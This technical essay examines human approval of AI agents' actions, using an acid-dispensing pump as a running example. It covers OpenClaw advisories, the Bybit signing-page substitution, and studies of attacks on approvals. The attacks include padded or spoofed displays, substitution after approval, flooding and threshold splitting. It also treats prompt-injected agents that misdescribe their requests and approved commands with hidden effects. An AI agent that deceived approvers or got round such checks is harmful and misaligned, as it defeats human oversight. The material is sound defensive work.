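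The number of flaws doesn't show that OpenClaw is less secure than other agent products, because a closed product could have the same flaws and publish no advisories. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* counted 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026, including 121 about the gateway's network interface and 77 about the rules for running commands. It links the last 247 partly to a growing number of researchers and a better process for reporting flaws. One researcher is credited with finding the flaws involving node identity and the search path, as well as the first one involving environment variables.

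Duplicate entries also make simple counts unreliable. GitLab's *GHSA-q86m-697p-h7fh* (2026), for example, is a withdrawn second entry for the search-path flaw. Published flaws don't show how often attackers succeed. The full advisory for CVE-2026-28466 credits the person who reported it and mentions no attack on a real user.

Most of Santos-Grueiro's 17 advisories also came from OpenClaw, so the audit of ten agent runtimes described in the next section is a better starting point for comparing products.

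## What does a valid approval fail to show?

If an order passes every check at pump 3, the chemist's key signed exactly that order. The signature doesn't show what her screen displayed when she signed, or whether the pump's software will do more than the order states, such as flushing extra acid out of the tube after each dose. It also doesn't show that 50 ml is a safe dose, since she may have approved that amount because of a doctored protocol. The acid can do harm in all three cases even though the controller works correctly.

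### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took cryptocurrency worth about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit without forging any signatures. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

Bybit kept the money in a wallet run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain, which paid out only if at least three authorised people had signed. The signers reviewed transactions on a website run by Safe, the wallet's maker. According to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*, Safe traced the break-in to a developer's laptop, which the attackers compromised in early February. The attackers then used active login tokens to get past the multi-factor authentication on Safe's cloud account. Elastic's *Bit ByBit* notes that an archived copy of the website from 19 February already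 contains their code.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain what the code did. For most visitors the site worked normally. When one of Bybit's signers was about to approve a transaction from this wallet, the code did four things:

1. It saved a copy of the transaction on the screen.
2. It replaced the transaction with a different one.
3. It sent the replacement to the signer's own wallet software for signature.
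4. It put the original back on the page, with the signature for the replacement attached.

The replacement looked like a transfer of zero tokens, but it ran a program written by the attackers. The program's "transfer" function overwrote the address where Bybit's wallet looked for its own code. From then on, the wallet ran the attackers' code, and the attackers emptied it.

The blockchain program had the same role as pump 3's controller. It checked that enough authorised people had signed this exact transaction, and they had. Comparing digests wouldn't have helped, because the signatures covered the replacement transaction, which nobody changed afterwards.

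Some of what the signers saw has to be inferred. Rivas and colleagues assume that the website showed the intended transfer. The signers' own wallets should have shown the replacement, but mostly as long strings of hexadecimal digits. The most important difference was that the "operation" field contained 1 instead of 0, and Bybit had approved a similar transaction before. Some hardware wallets can't display such fields, so their owners have to sign without seeing them.

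*What you see is what you sign* is the principle that the display must show exactly what the signature covers. This is hard to guarantee when whoever controls the display would benefit from a mismatch. With AI agents, that is often the agent itself, since it writes the text that asks for approval. OpenClaw broke the principle when its approval screen showed different text from the command the node ran, although no agent caused that mismatch.

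### Seven properties and twelve attacks

People often compare the approval of an agent's action to the second factor in a login, such as a code sent to a phone. *Approve What, Exactly?* argues that the comparison holds only under two conditions. Taking over the agent must not be enough to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that runs. The researchers divide these conditions into seven properties:

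| Property | What it means at pump 3 |
|---|---|
| Agent independence | The planner can't read, forge or answer the approval request |
| Effect binding | Only the order whose digest the chemist signed can run |
| Freshness and single use | The approval expires and allows one dose at most |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted software builds the display from the order, and different orders look different |
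| Non-repudiation | An auditor who has only her public key can verify what her device signed |
| Scope integrity | A standing approval frees only the details she agreed to leave open |
| Flood resistance | The planner can't get approval by asking again and again |

The pump's controller can ensure that an approval applies only to the exact command the chemist signed and is used only once, and auditors can verify the signature made with her passkey. But no check at the pump can ensure that her screen displayed the command accurately or that she wasn't flooded with approval requests, because both depend on what happens before she signs.

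Agent independence is easy to lose. In one case the researchers cite, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both answers came from the outsider who had requested the reset, in the same chat.

They then devised twelve attacks and tested several designs against those that applied. The designs included AP2, Google's payment protocol; Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which includes an approval protocol; and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. They reviewed OpenClaw's code without running it, and derived the results for agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, from a separate audit. "Partly" means that the attack had a limited effect, depended on how a developer used the design, or relied on an assumption its makers had stated.

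| Attack | What it could look like in the laboratory | Where it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Amount cancellation | An order lists 50 ml and −45 ml, so a check that adds them up finds 5 | Frameworks, partly |
| Decoy recipient | A harmless-looking field names a second flask | Nowhere |
| Grant stretching | The planner uses a standing approval for water to order acid | OpenClaw, partly |
| Padding | Hundreds of invisible characters push "50 ml" off the screen | MCP |
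| Label spoofing | The planner names a field "Checked by pump 3" | MCP; frameworks, partly |
| One display for two orders | Orders for 5 ml and 50 ml look identical | MCP; AP2 and frameworks, partly |
| Enrolment squatting | The planner registers its own key for a chemist who has none | Nowhere |
| Ambiguous encoding | Two different orders produce the same signed bytes | Microsoft, partly |
| Control of the signing page | The page shows one order and the device signs another | Frameworks |
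| Substitution after approval | 5 ml becomes 50 ml once the chemist has agreed | Frameworks; MCP, partly |
| Flooding | The planner sends requests until she approves one | Microsoft, partly |
| Threshold splitting | Ten 5 ml orders each stay below the limit that requires approval | AP2, partly |

MCP had the worst results for display. Its forms show the user a question from a tool, and the software passed on the tool's text unchanged, including 400 blank characters. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the user accepted. Under MCP's specification, developers are already supposed to handle sensitive requests on a separate web page instead.

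AP2's signed mandates resisted every binding attack the researchers ran. Its sample approval card was weaker. The card shows a name the merchant chose, but the mandate identifies the merchant by a separate ID, so two merchants can look the same to the buyer. The researchers rated Microsoft's design the strongest of those from other developers. Its encoding problem could make programs in other languages compute different digests for some decimal numbers, but this would only cause them to refuse valid approvals.

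### Ten agent runtimes

The audit covered ten *runtimes*, the software that carries out an agent's steps and pauses it for approval. The researchers ran test programs on nine, using a stand-in for the AI model. After each approval, they tried to change the action, reuse the approval and open many requests at once.

| Runtime | Runs only what the user approved | Approval works once | Limits the number of requests |
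|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Not after a rollback | No |
| LangGraph | No | Not after a rollback | No |
| Google ADK | Unless someone edits the stored session | Not after a rollback | No |
| Agno | No | Not after a rollback | No |
| Pydantic AI | No | Not after a rollback | No |
| CrewAI, approval gate | No, but the gap is minor | Yes | Not tested |
| AutoGen, approval gate | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
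| MCP Python SDK | Yes, because the tool's server keeps the arguments | Not applicable | No |

A rollback restores the agent to an earlier saved state. In five runtimes, the approval then worked a second time because it had no nonce of its own. Pump 3 would have the same problem after restoring an old backup of its nonce list. AutoGen's general prompt for user input, which is separate from its approval gate, had no limit on requests either. The ninth runtime tested, smolagents, has no approval step. The current approval screen in the tenth, OpenClaw, makes invisible characters visible and limits the length of the text.

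Another researcher had reported the flaw in Agno versions up to 3.0.9, but *Approve What, Exactly?* found that someone could still change an approved action in 3.1.3. The paper's researchers didn't contact the maintainers because the type of attack was already public.

The researchers also concluded from reading the runtimes' interfaces that none produces a signed approval that someone else could verify. If the laboratory built its planner on one of these runtimes, pump 3's controller would have no signed approval to check until the laboratory added the chemist's signature itself. The audit describes default behaviour, which a careful team can improve. It leaves out Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, three of the best-known coding agents, because the researchers wrote test procedures for them but didn't run those procedures.

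### A display the agent can't write

The researchers built ASU (Agent Step-Up) as a defence. The agent sends each proposed action to a gateway on another machine, which converts it to canonical form and builds an approval card from the result. The user's phone signs a digest of the action with a passkey. The gateway then runs its stored copy of the action, so later changes by the agent have no effect.

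The card lists every recipient in its title, puts text values in quotation marks and replaces runs of blank characters with a visible marker. Field names chosen by the agent appear in a separate part of the card to reduce the risk that someone mistakes them for trusted labels. The agent's own explanation goes in a collapsed box marked as untrusted. The title might read "Dispense 50 ml acid from pump 3", regardless of how the planner described the order.

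The researchers checked 53 statements about ASU and several weaker designs with the protocol checker Tamarin, and every result matched their expectations. For ASU, Tamarin proved that no approval can run twice. It also proved that an action runs only if the user approved that action, provided that three assumptions hold:

- The user decides from the card's trusted fields and not from the agent's explanation.
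- Only the owner of the device can register the user's first key.
- The page that requests the signature shows the same action that it sends to the device.

When the researchers dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. The proofs are useful mainly for identifying what the laboratory still has to protect, but they can't show that a chemist will read the card.

At Bybit, the page that requested the signatures misrepresented the transaction. ASU would be vulnerable to the same attack if an attacker controlled its approval page, because a passkey device signs without displaying what it signs. Rivas and colleagues recommend hardware wallets that show the transaction on their own screens, though the transaction substituted at Bybit would still have been hard to read there. An acid order is much simpler, so a signing device for the laboratory could decode the order itself and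 display "acid, 50 ml, pump 3". The chemist would then no longer depend on the web page.

### How much the display helped

The researchers tested ASU and eight other approval designs in 27,108 scripted trials with simulated approvers. Attacks that changed or reused an action after approval succeeded every time if the approval didn't identify the action, but always failed against ASU.

To study lying agents, they used AgentDojo, an existing collection of tasks and attacks for AI agents. In 609 combinations of a task and an attack, the agent claimed to be doing what the user wanted while requesting what the attacker wanted. The table shows how often the attack succeeded:

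| Simulated approver | Agent writes the card | ASU's card | ASU's card without the agent's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the displayed action with the task | 54% | 3% | 3% |
| Believes the agent's text whenever it appears | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The fall from 54% to 3% is a best case, because the approver in the top row never misses a difference. The remaining 3% came from actions, such as fetching a web page, that the rules allowed without approval. The approver in the second row may be closer to a tired chemist, and the result there suggests leaving the planner's explanation off the card. The study had no human subjects, so it can't show how often real people would notice an attack.

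The phone made no measurable difference. A trusted card on the agent's own computer, without a signature, did as well as ASU in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons and in every AgentDojo comparison. The three exceptions came from standing approvals, which only ASU offered. This is a weak test of the phone, because the simulated attackers never took over the computer's display. The reasons to use a separate device are that threat and the signature, which a third party can verify and pump 3's controller needs anyway.

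Standing approvals protected a fairly attentive approver from having to judge a changed recipient. But with a careless approver, they raised the attack's success rate from 30% to 70%, because a single click also approved later actions.

### Language models as approvers

Some agents already send approval requests to a language model instead of a person. A model is cheap, doesn't get tired, and could review the planner's 360 orders an hour. The researchers tested 15 models from nine vendors on this job, using 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly suspicious. Each model was given the user's original request and decided whether to approve the agent's action.

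The models refused 30% of the attacks when they had only the agent's description, and 98% when they had the trusted card. In one case, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to the attacker. All 15 models approved the email when they had only the agent's description, which didn't mention the copy, but refused it when they had the card, which listed both recipients.

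The card also made the models refuse 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none when they were given the agent's description. Most of these refusals came from the test materials, because the researchers had used text such as "report placeholder" to avoid real content. The models gave this text as the reason for 88 of the 103 mistaken refusals. Without those 88, the rate would be about 2%. Similar refusals are likely if the laboratory's cards contain test data or unexplained codes.

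A model was most likely to miss an attack on the card when the altered value looked plausible, such as an account number with two digits swapped. A volume of 8 ml instead of 5 ml would be similar. Some of the attacks were designed not to show up in the agent's description, so the 30% partly reflects which attacks the researchers chose.

These results support using a model to screen orders before they reach the chemist, as long as it reads the trusted card. They give less support for letting a model approve acid orders by itself, because the test had only 34 requests and a hijacked planner could vary its wording until the model accepted an order.

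### When an approved command does more than it says

A more readable display might not have protected Bybit. "Transfer 0 tokens" accurately named the function that the replacement called, but did not show that the function would give away control of the wallet.

Ordinary software can cause the same kind of unexpected result without an attacker. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Code harmless tasks and checked whether it did anything beyond what the user had approved. In one task, which used Git, a program that records versions of files, the settings allowed the exact command `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves the files selected for the next version. But the project had a hook, a script that Git runs automatically before each commit, that selected every changed file. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included private notes that nobody had meant to save. In 10 others,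 Claude Code refused the commit because the model had tried to limit it to one file, so the command no longer matched the approved text.

Wang sorted such failures into six classes and ran 19 or 20 valid tests of each, with two versions for tools. The last column shows the effect of applying a proposed defence, the Approval Token, to recordings of the same runs.

| Class | What happened | Runs affected | With the token |
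|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An approved test command read a file that the permission didn't mention | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Argument | The hook added files to an approved commit | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Temporal | A permission meant for one session worked in another | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Tool, different name | The agent tried another tool to reach the network | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Tool, same name | An approved command name started a different program | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
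| Delegation | A helper agent used the main agent's permission | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Semantic | The command's description didn't name the file it touched | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The token is a MAC over seven facts, including the agent, the session, the tool and the permitted command. It stopped the delegation and temporal failures because the request's agent or session differed from the token's. In the scope and argument tests, the commands that caused the failures matched the approval in all but one case. The token covers only the command, and the unwanted effect came from another program that the approved command started.

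The same-name test shows that the agent itself may be able to do little to prevent an unauthorized write. The settings let it read files with the command `cat`, but Wang had made that name run a program that also wrote to a file. In one run, the model declined to use its read permission to write, on the grounds that this would be wrong, but its own `cat` command had already changed the file.

A fuller digest solves only part of this. If the chemist's approval covers the hook's contents, nobody can change the hook after she signs. In these tests, however, the hook was there before the approval, so she would have signed it without knowing what it did, and the digest would have matched. Wang concludes that someone would have to examine a command's likely effects before approval, which the study didn't attempt.

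*Approval Laundering* is a working draft that covers one product with one model. Wang planted the hooks and misleading programs, so the rates don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary projects. Wang also chose the definition of when an action exceeded its approval, and a user might have understood some permissions more broadly. The temporal test used an invented label for the earlier session and didn't reproduce two real sessions. The runs weren't fully independent, because summaries of earlier sessions had leaked into later ones.

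### Limiting what a task can do

The node can restrict what a command is able to do, even when nobody can predict everything it will do. A *sandbox* limits a program, and any program it starts, to certain files, devices and network connections. In the scope test, a sandbox that blocked access to the extra file would have prevented the breach, whatever the test command tried to read.

A sandbox doesn't help when the harm falls within the permitted area. Git has to write to the project to save anything, so the hook could still have added the private notes. For reversible work, the laboratory can run the command on a copy first and show the approver the result. It can also turn hooks off.

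Dispensing acid requires a limit on the volume that actually reaches the flask. Suppose a technician has set pump 3's software to flush the tube after each dose, which pushes another 2 ml into the flask. If the chemist approves 5 ml, the flask receives 7 ml. At 400 motor steps per millilitre, the approved 5 ml takes 2,000 steps. A small program that controls only the motor could stop it after 2,000 steps for that order, regardless of which script is running. The flush would then need its own approval.

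The most reliable limit is to remove abilities the task never needs. Bybit mostly used its wallet for simple transfers, but the wallet could also run any outside program and give it full control of the wallet. Rivas and colleagues argue that a wallet built only for transfers would have lacked that ability and made transactions easier to read. They also suggest checking each transaction against fixed rules before sending it. Likewise, pump 3's controller should accept only "dispense" and "stop", rather than every command its operating system can run.

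### When the approver agrees to something harmful

Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text for an agent to follow, can produce a harmful order that the approval card describes accurately. If the planner takes the 50 ml from a doctored protocol, the card shows 50 ml, and so does the protocol when the chemist checks it. She then signs the order, and pump 3 carries it out exactly as approved.

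Attackers can get such text to an agent in many ways. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied eight coding agents and found that outsiders could plant instructions for all of them, for example in files or web pages that the agent reads.

A trusted card helps if the approver has something reliable to compare it with. When the agents in AgentDojo described their injected actions honestly, a simulated approver let through 6% of the attacks if it saw the full card and 20% if the card showed only the recipient and the amount. But the simulated approver always knew what the user had asked for. The chemist may have asked the planner only for a certain compound and let it choose the volumes, in which case she has no volumes of her own to compare with the card. *Approve What, Exactly?* excludes people who knowingly approve a harmful action from the threats it considers, so its 3% is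 weak evidence about her.

She needs a source that the planner and the attacker can't both influence. The laboratory could keep its own reviewed protocols, signed by the chemists who tested them, and the card could warn her when an order departs from them. For dangerous doses, a second chemist could calculate the volume before seeing the planner's figure. A fixed maximum of 10 ml in the controller would stop the 50 ml order even if she signed it, but a harmful order for 8 ml would still pass.

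### Asking until someone agrees

A hijacked planner can get a bad order approved by sending requests until the chemist makes a mistake. Suppose she wrongly approves one in five bad orders (an invented figure). After 30 bad orders, the chance that she has approved at least one is 1 − 0.8³⁰, or 99.9%. If three refusals lock the planner out, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8³, which is still 49%.

The simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?* gave similar results. Against an approver who sometimes missed details, flooding succeeded every time without limits and in 45% to 60% of trials with limits like ASU's. ASU allows one open request per session and six calls a minute, and it locks an agent out after three refusals. Rate limits help, but they can't make up for an approver who errs this often.

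Asking for approval less often can reduce fatigue, but it leaves more actions unchecked. In another simulation, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the approver had to confirm everything and in 62% when nothing needed approval. When only amounts and new recipients needed approval, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, and most of those attacks used actions that no longer required it. The ranking of these policies changed with the assumptions about fatigue, so the results don't establish which is best.

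An attacker can also stay below the limit that triggers an approval request. In one scripted attack, the agent split $500 into ten payments of $50, and the attack succeeded every time unless the gateway also limited the total over a period. If the laboratory lets small doses through on a program's approval, pump 3's controller should count all the acid it has dispensed in the past hour. Once that total reaches the limit, even a 1 ml order should require the chemist's approval.

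## Should every node verify, or a gateway in front of them?

A laboratory with 40 pumps can run the checks on all 40 controllers, or on a single gateway, which here means a checkpoint between the dispatcher and the pumps that every order must pass through. In OpenClaw, the gateway is the dispatcher itself. An option between checking on the controllers and checking at a gateway is a *companion process*, often called a sidecar, which is a small separate program on each controller that does the checking for the main program.

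*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) lists the same three placements for an authorisation program. It argues that they are equally secure if every call with an effect passes through the check and the policy stays out of the agent's reach. That holds while the checker works properly, but the placements differ in how hard it is to block every route around the check and in how much an attacker gains by taking over the checker.

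### Three places for the check

| Placement | What the laboratory must trust | How an order could avoid the check | What one compromise exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside each controller | The controller's software, stored keys and clock | Another program on the controller drives the motor | One pump |
| Companion process on each controller | The companion, the operating system that isolates it, and often the main program | The main program ignores a refusal or never asks | One pump |
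| Gateway that alone holds the credentials | The gateway and its store of credentials | Someone steals a credential or finds a route that needs none | All 40 pumps |

The table assumes each pump has its own secret keys. All the controllers run the same software, so an attacker who finds a bug in one can try it on the others, but has to reach each of them separately.

If the main program still drives the motor, a companion process can only advise it. This is true of the verifier contract that Kondoju proposes, in which the main program starts the verifier, sends it one request and reads one answer. An intruder in the main program could ignore a refusal. The main program also supplies the time, so the intruder could make an expired order look current. Even without an intruder, the main program might mishandle a verifier that hangs, crashes or prints extra text after its answer. Kondoju therefore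 provides 27 test verifiers, most of which misbehave in some such way, to confirm that the main program refuses the order.

The arrangement is stronger if the operating system lets only the companion use the motor. The main program can then be large and change often, because a bug in it can't dispense acid. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) favours companion processes for the more practical reason that one design works with many agents without changes to their code.

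A gateway controls an action only if nothing else can trigger it. For a cloud database, the laboratory can keep the only password on the gateway. For pump 3, the controller would have to reject any order without the gateway's signature or MAC, so the gateway design still needs one check at the pump.

### The case for a gateway

Several recent designs described as zero trust depend on a trusted central component. *Agyn* (2026), a platform for running AI agents, gives every agent its own certificate, but the services behind its gateway rely on the gateway to tell them which agent is calling. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes zero trust for agents as moving the enforcement point to the tool call. In *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), Li, Niu and colleagues put a monitoring program on each machine in a cluster and send its reports to a central verifier, which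 they assume is uncompromised. Their system usually detected attacks in under a second, which may be fast enough to limit a data leak, but a pump could release acid in that time.

These designs distrust the agent and the network, but not the gateway or verifier. NIST's zero-trust guidance permits this.

A gateway makes access easier to manage. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) compares a gateway with separate authentication on each of N tool servers. The gateway needs one registration with the company's login system instead of N, and it keeps one audit trail. When an employee leaves, an administrator can revoke access centrally instead of contacting every team. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a similar broker checks every tool call, and revoking one agent's token also revokes the tokens derived from it.

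With a gateway, the laboratory would have one set of rules and one nonce store. If the chemist approved "5 ml from whichever acid pump is free", the gateway could make sure only one pump acted on it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which puts a gateway in front of all the tools on a computing cluster, also stresses that the gateway must check arguments. An agent allowed to resize a service can shut it down by setting its size to 0.

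Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, tested a gateway of this kind with eight attacks on 15 language models. Among the models that completed the test, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%. The gateway blocked every call the models attempted, and its decisions added at most 0.03 milliseconds. Kodathala points out that a policy that forbids a tool will obviously block it, so the more useful finding is that whether a forbidden call went through no longer depended on the model. In a banking test, the same strictness blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

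Kodathala also found that when two agent programs kept their built-in shell, file and web tools, the model used those and never went through the gateway. Administrators can find and disable such tools, or confine the agent to a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest remedy is to keep every password and key on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it can't log in anywhere.

### The case for the node

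An attacker who takes over a gateway's machine defeats the whole design, as Kodathala acknowledges. Dividing the work among several components helps only partly. *AID-Guard* (2026) gives its components separate keys and limits what a hijacked planner can do, but its guarantees fail if an attacker compromises the gateway or the component that performs the effect. *SecureClaw* (2026) has an optional version that splits the policy decision between two evaluators, but one malicious evaluator can still corrupt the decision.

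An intruder in the gateway would have the same power over the 40 pumps as an intruder in a trusted dispatcher. A gateway can be simpler than a dispatcher and read fewer kinds of input, so it should be harder to break into. But if every controller verifies the chemist's signature, no machine between the chemist and the controllers can authorise a dose.

Less can also go wrong between the check and the effect when the node does the checking. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for company agents, checks an approval when it sends a request, and withdrawing the approval later can't recall that request. If the network delivers the request late or twice, the target has to detect the problem, so even a perfect gateway wouldn't replace pump 3's own nonce list.

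The laboratory can use both a gateway and checks at each node. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes its gateway as an additional layer that doesn't replace the target's own authorisation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes companion processes that apply local rules and a central gateway that handles limits spanning several agents. The laboratory's gateway could limit the total acid from all pumps, while pump 3 verifies that the chemist approved this dose.

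### The proof-of-execution prototype

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) keeps the gateway but makes its decisions verifiable afterwards. An AI planner proposes an action, and the gateway signs a decision to allow or deny it. An effector performs allowed actions, and a recorder adds every event to a chain of signed records. A validator then checks that the chain follows rules, such as that each effect must follow a valid decision and a refused action must have no effect.

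The record is reliable only if it includes every change. Rhodes and Kang therefore require that only the effector hold credentials for making changes, and that it obtain a signed acknowledgement from the recorder before each one. They prove that every change then has an earlier record, as long as the recorder's signing key is safe. One leaked credential breaks this guarantee, and in the laboratory, where the effector would be pump 3's controller, any other way to drive the motor would count as a leak.

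They measured the added time on one computer:

| Workload | Without the system | With the system | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 4.1 ms | 6.8 ms | 2.7 ms, or 65.9% |
| Five steps | 18.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 2.5 ms, or 13.6% |
| 50 actions in parallel | 61.2 ms | 63.9 ms | 2.7 ms, or 4.4% |

The percentage falls because a nearly constant delay is a smaller share of a longer job. A gateway decision took 1.1 ms, so 50 decisions in a row would have taken 55 ms. The parallel batch must therefore have shared or overlapped most of that work, which might not be possible for 40 pumps with separate approvals. The measurements also leave out delays between machines. Rhodes and Kang, who work at the company AlphaBitCore, call the measurements preliminary.

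The validator rejected all the records from 10,000 attempts to bypass the gateway. This shows that it can detect a bypass, but not that the system would prevent one. To prevent one, pump 3's controller would have to check the gateway's decision before starting the motor. The security proof also assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway. If pump 3 also required the chemist's signature, that assumption would be unnecessary.

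### Costs across 40 pumps

Computing time is the smallest drawback. The signature check took about 2.5 ms in eBay's payment simulation. *AIP* (2026), an identity protocol for agents, verifies tokens without contacting a server and added less than a millisecond to calls within one machine. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) reports a median of 5.11 ms for all the security processing in a simulated healthcare claim that passed between four parties. At that speed, 360 orders an hour would take less than two seconds of computing. A controller 100 times slower would delay each dose by about half a second.

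A MAC would save time, but its shared key remains a weakness. In the healthcare test, Donno and colleagues used such a key to forge evidence of authority.

Replacing keys takes more effort than checking signatures. When a chemist gets a new phone, the administrators have to update one key list if a gateway verifies, but 40 if every pump does. If each pump independently has a 1% chance of missing the update, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. For a planned change, the administrators can add the new key, wait for a signed confirmation from every pump and then remove the old key. After a theft they can't wait, so they have to put the stolen key on the withdrawal list.

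Nodes can end up with different versions of the policy in the same way. *ZeroGate* (2026) speeds up decisions with a local copy of the policy, but warns that a matching hash doesn't show that the copy is current. If pump 3 still has version 11 of the acid rules, it refuses an approval that names version 12. The refusal is inconvenient but reveals the problem. The danger is that the pump will accept an approval signed under version 11 after the laboratory has tightened the rules. The laboratory can prevent this by including the current version number in the withdrawal list.

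The laboratory also has to monitor 40 clocks, because a slow clock makes a pump accept expired orders and a fast one makes it refuse valid ones. Each controller can include its time in its signed reports, so a program can raise an alarm when a clock is more than a few seconds off. A gateway has only one clock to maintain, but an error in it affects every pump.

A gateway makes outages worse. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) warns that a gateway can become a single point of failure, and advises operators to decide in advance whether it should allow or refuse calls when it malfunctions. For acid it should refuse, so a gateway that works 99.9% of the time would stop all 40 pumps for nearly nine hours a year. The gateway in *Bounded Agents* also denies actions when it can't store evidence of them. If the evidence store is equally reliable and fails independently, the total rises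 to about 17.5 hours.

A second gateway would shorten these outages, but the two would need to share nonces. Otherwise, the same approval could be used at both. Controllers that verify for themselves can keep working through a short outage of the approval service. They stop when their withdrawal lists become too old, which takes two minutes in the earlier example.

Some devices can't verify public-key signatures because they have too little memory or nobody can change their software. The laboratory can give such a pump its own small gateway, connected by a dedicated cable. The gateway verifies the chemist's signature, and the pump executes every command it receives over the cable. If the pump can compute a MAC, the gateway can also authenticate and number its commands so that someone who taps the cable can't forge or replay them. One gateway could serve a bench of five pumps, but a break-in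 at the gateway would expose all five.

### When the node itself is compromised

An intruder who takes over pump 3's controller can skip its checks and run the motor. The intruder can also read the pump's orders and sign false reports with the controller's key. But the chemist's signature still protects the other pumps.

A compromised controller can also fail to report what it does. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) raises this problem for systems that move verification out of a central gateway, and suggests that each verifier send signed receipts to a shared log. A missing receipt for an approved dose would then be suspicious. But the log wouldn't reveal an unreported dose that nobody had approved, because no receipt would be expected. To detect one, the laboratory would need a level sensor in the acid bottle, wired to a different controller.

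*Remote attestation* lets another machine check which software a controller has started. A security chip in the controller keeps a value R. Before each piece of software S starts, the software already running sends the digest of S to the chip, which computes

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(S))

where H is again a hash function. No program can set R directly, so its final value depends on everything the controller loaded and in what order. To check pump 3, a verifier sends a fresh nonce, and the chip signs the nonce and R with a key that never leaves it. The verifier then compares R with the value for the approved software. If they differ, the laboratory can stop sending orders to that pump.

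*ACLE-MCP* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls just before a resource carries them out, tested statements of this kind with a software imitation of the chip. Such a test can show that the verification works, but the imitation can't protect its key from an intruder who controls the machine it runs on. Even with a real chip, R describes the software as it was when it loaded, so R doesn't change if an attacker later exploits a bug in the approved software.

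Correct software can also receive a harmful order. An AI system might pass attestation, read a misleading document and then tell a device to open a valve. *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for AI Accelerators and Confidential Workloads* (Das, 2026) proposes that the component that causes the effect, called the *finality sink*, should require authorisation for that exact action. The sink could be a gateway, a device's controller or the program that receives the request. The system can do the slow attestation beforehand and keep the result, so that each action needs only a quick check. The draft describes ten test cases but has no published code or timings.

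*Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026), a companion draft, requires two checks. A protected component, such as a secure chip or an isolated part of a processor, validates the action and issues an authorisation for it. The sink then verifies this authorisation immediately before the effect. A gateway qualifies as a sink only if the effect is impossible without its approval, and every other route to the same effect needs an equivalent check.

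Both are individual Internet-Drafts from September 2026 that expire in March 2027, and the IETF has endorsed neither. Das is an independent inventor with pending patents on related techniques. The second draft has working code, which passed all 58 of its tests and ran the complete sequence in a median of 0.39 ms. But it ran as ordinary Python on one machine, with a simple input in place of real attestation. Das acknowledges that the timings don't apply to secure hardware.

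The design also depends on the component that issues authorisations. Each sink checks that component's authorisation, not the chemist's signature, so a single issuer for all 40 pumps would carry the same risk as trusting the dispatcher. The laboratory could avoid this by having each sink check the chemist's signature too.

Trusted hardware would help pump 3 most if it sat between the controller and the motor. A small chip could hold the approvers' public keys, verify orders and be the only part able to power the motor. An intruder in the controller's main software then couldn't dispense an unapproved dose. A counter in the chip that only goes up would also prevent replays after someone restores an old backup. The chip's program would still have to be correct, and a person standing at the pump could bypass the chip by connecting the motor to a battery.

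### A rule for choosing

The laboratory should first ask whether people can undo a task's effect. If they can't, the node should verify the approver's signature. More nodes mean more keys, rules and clocks to maintain, which favours a gateway, but they also increase the damage that an intruder in the gateway could do.

The dispatcher's exposure matters mainly for reversible tasks. A dispatcher is exposed if an AI model runs it, if it reads files or messages that outsiders can influence, or if people can reach it from other networks.

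| Effect | Dispatcher | A few nodes | Many nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | Exposed or not | Each node verifies the approver's signature | The same, with a gateway for limits across nodes |
| Reversible | Exposed | Each node verifies, or a companion process does | A separate gateway alone holds the credentials |
| Reversible | Not exposed | The dispatcher checks | The dispatcher checks |

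In the last two rows, a node that relies on a gateway or dispatcher should still verify that the order came from it. A node too weak to verify an approver's signature needs its own small gateway.

By this rule, each acid pump does its own verification, and the rinse-water pumps can share a gateway. If someone might refill a water pump with acid, the laboratory should treat it as an acid pump from the start.
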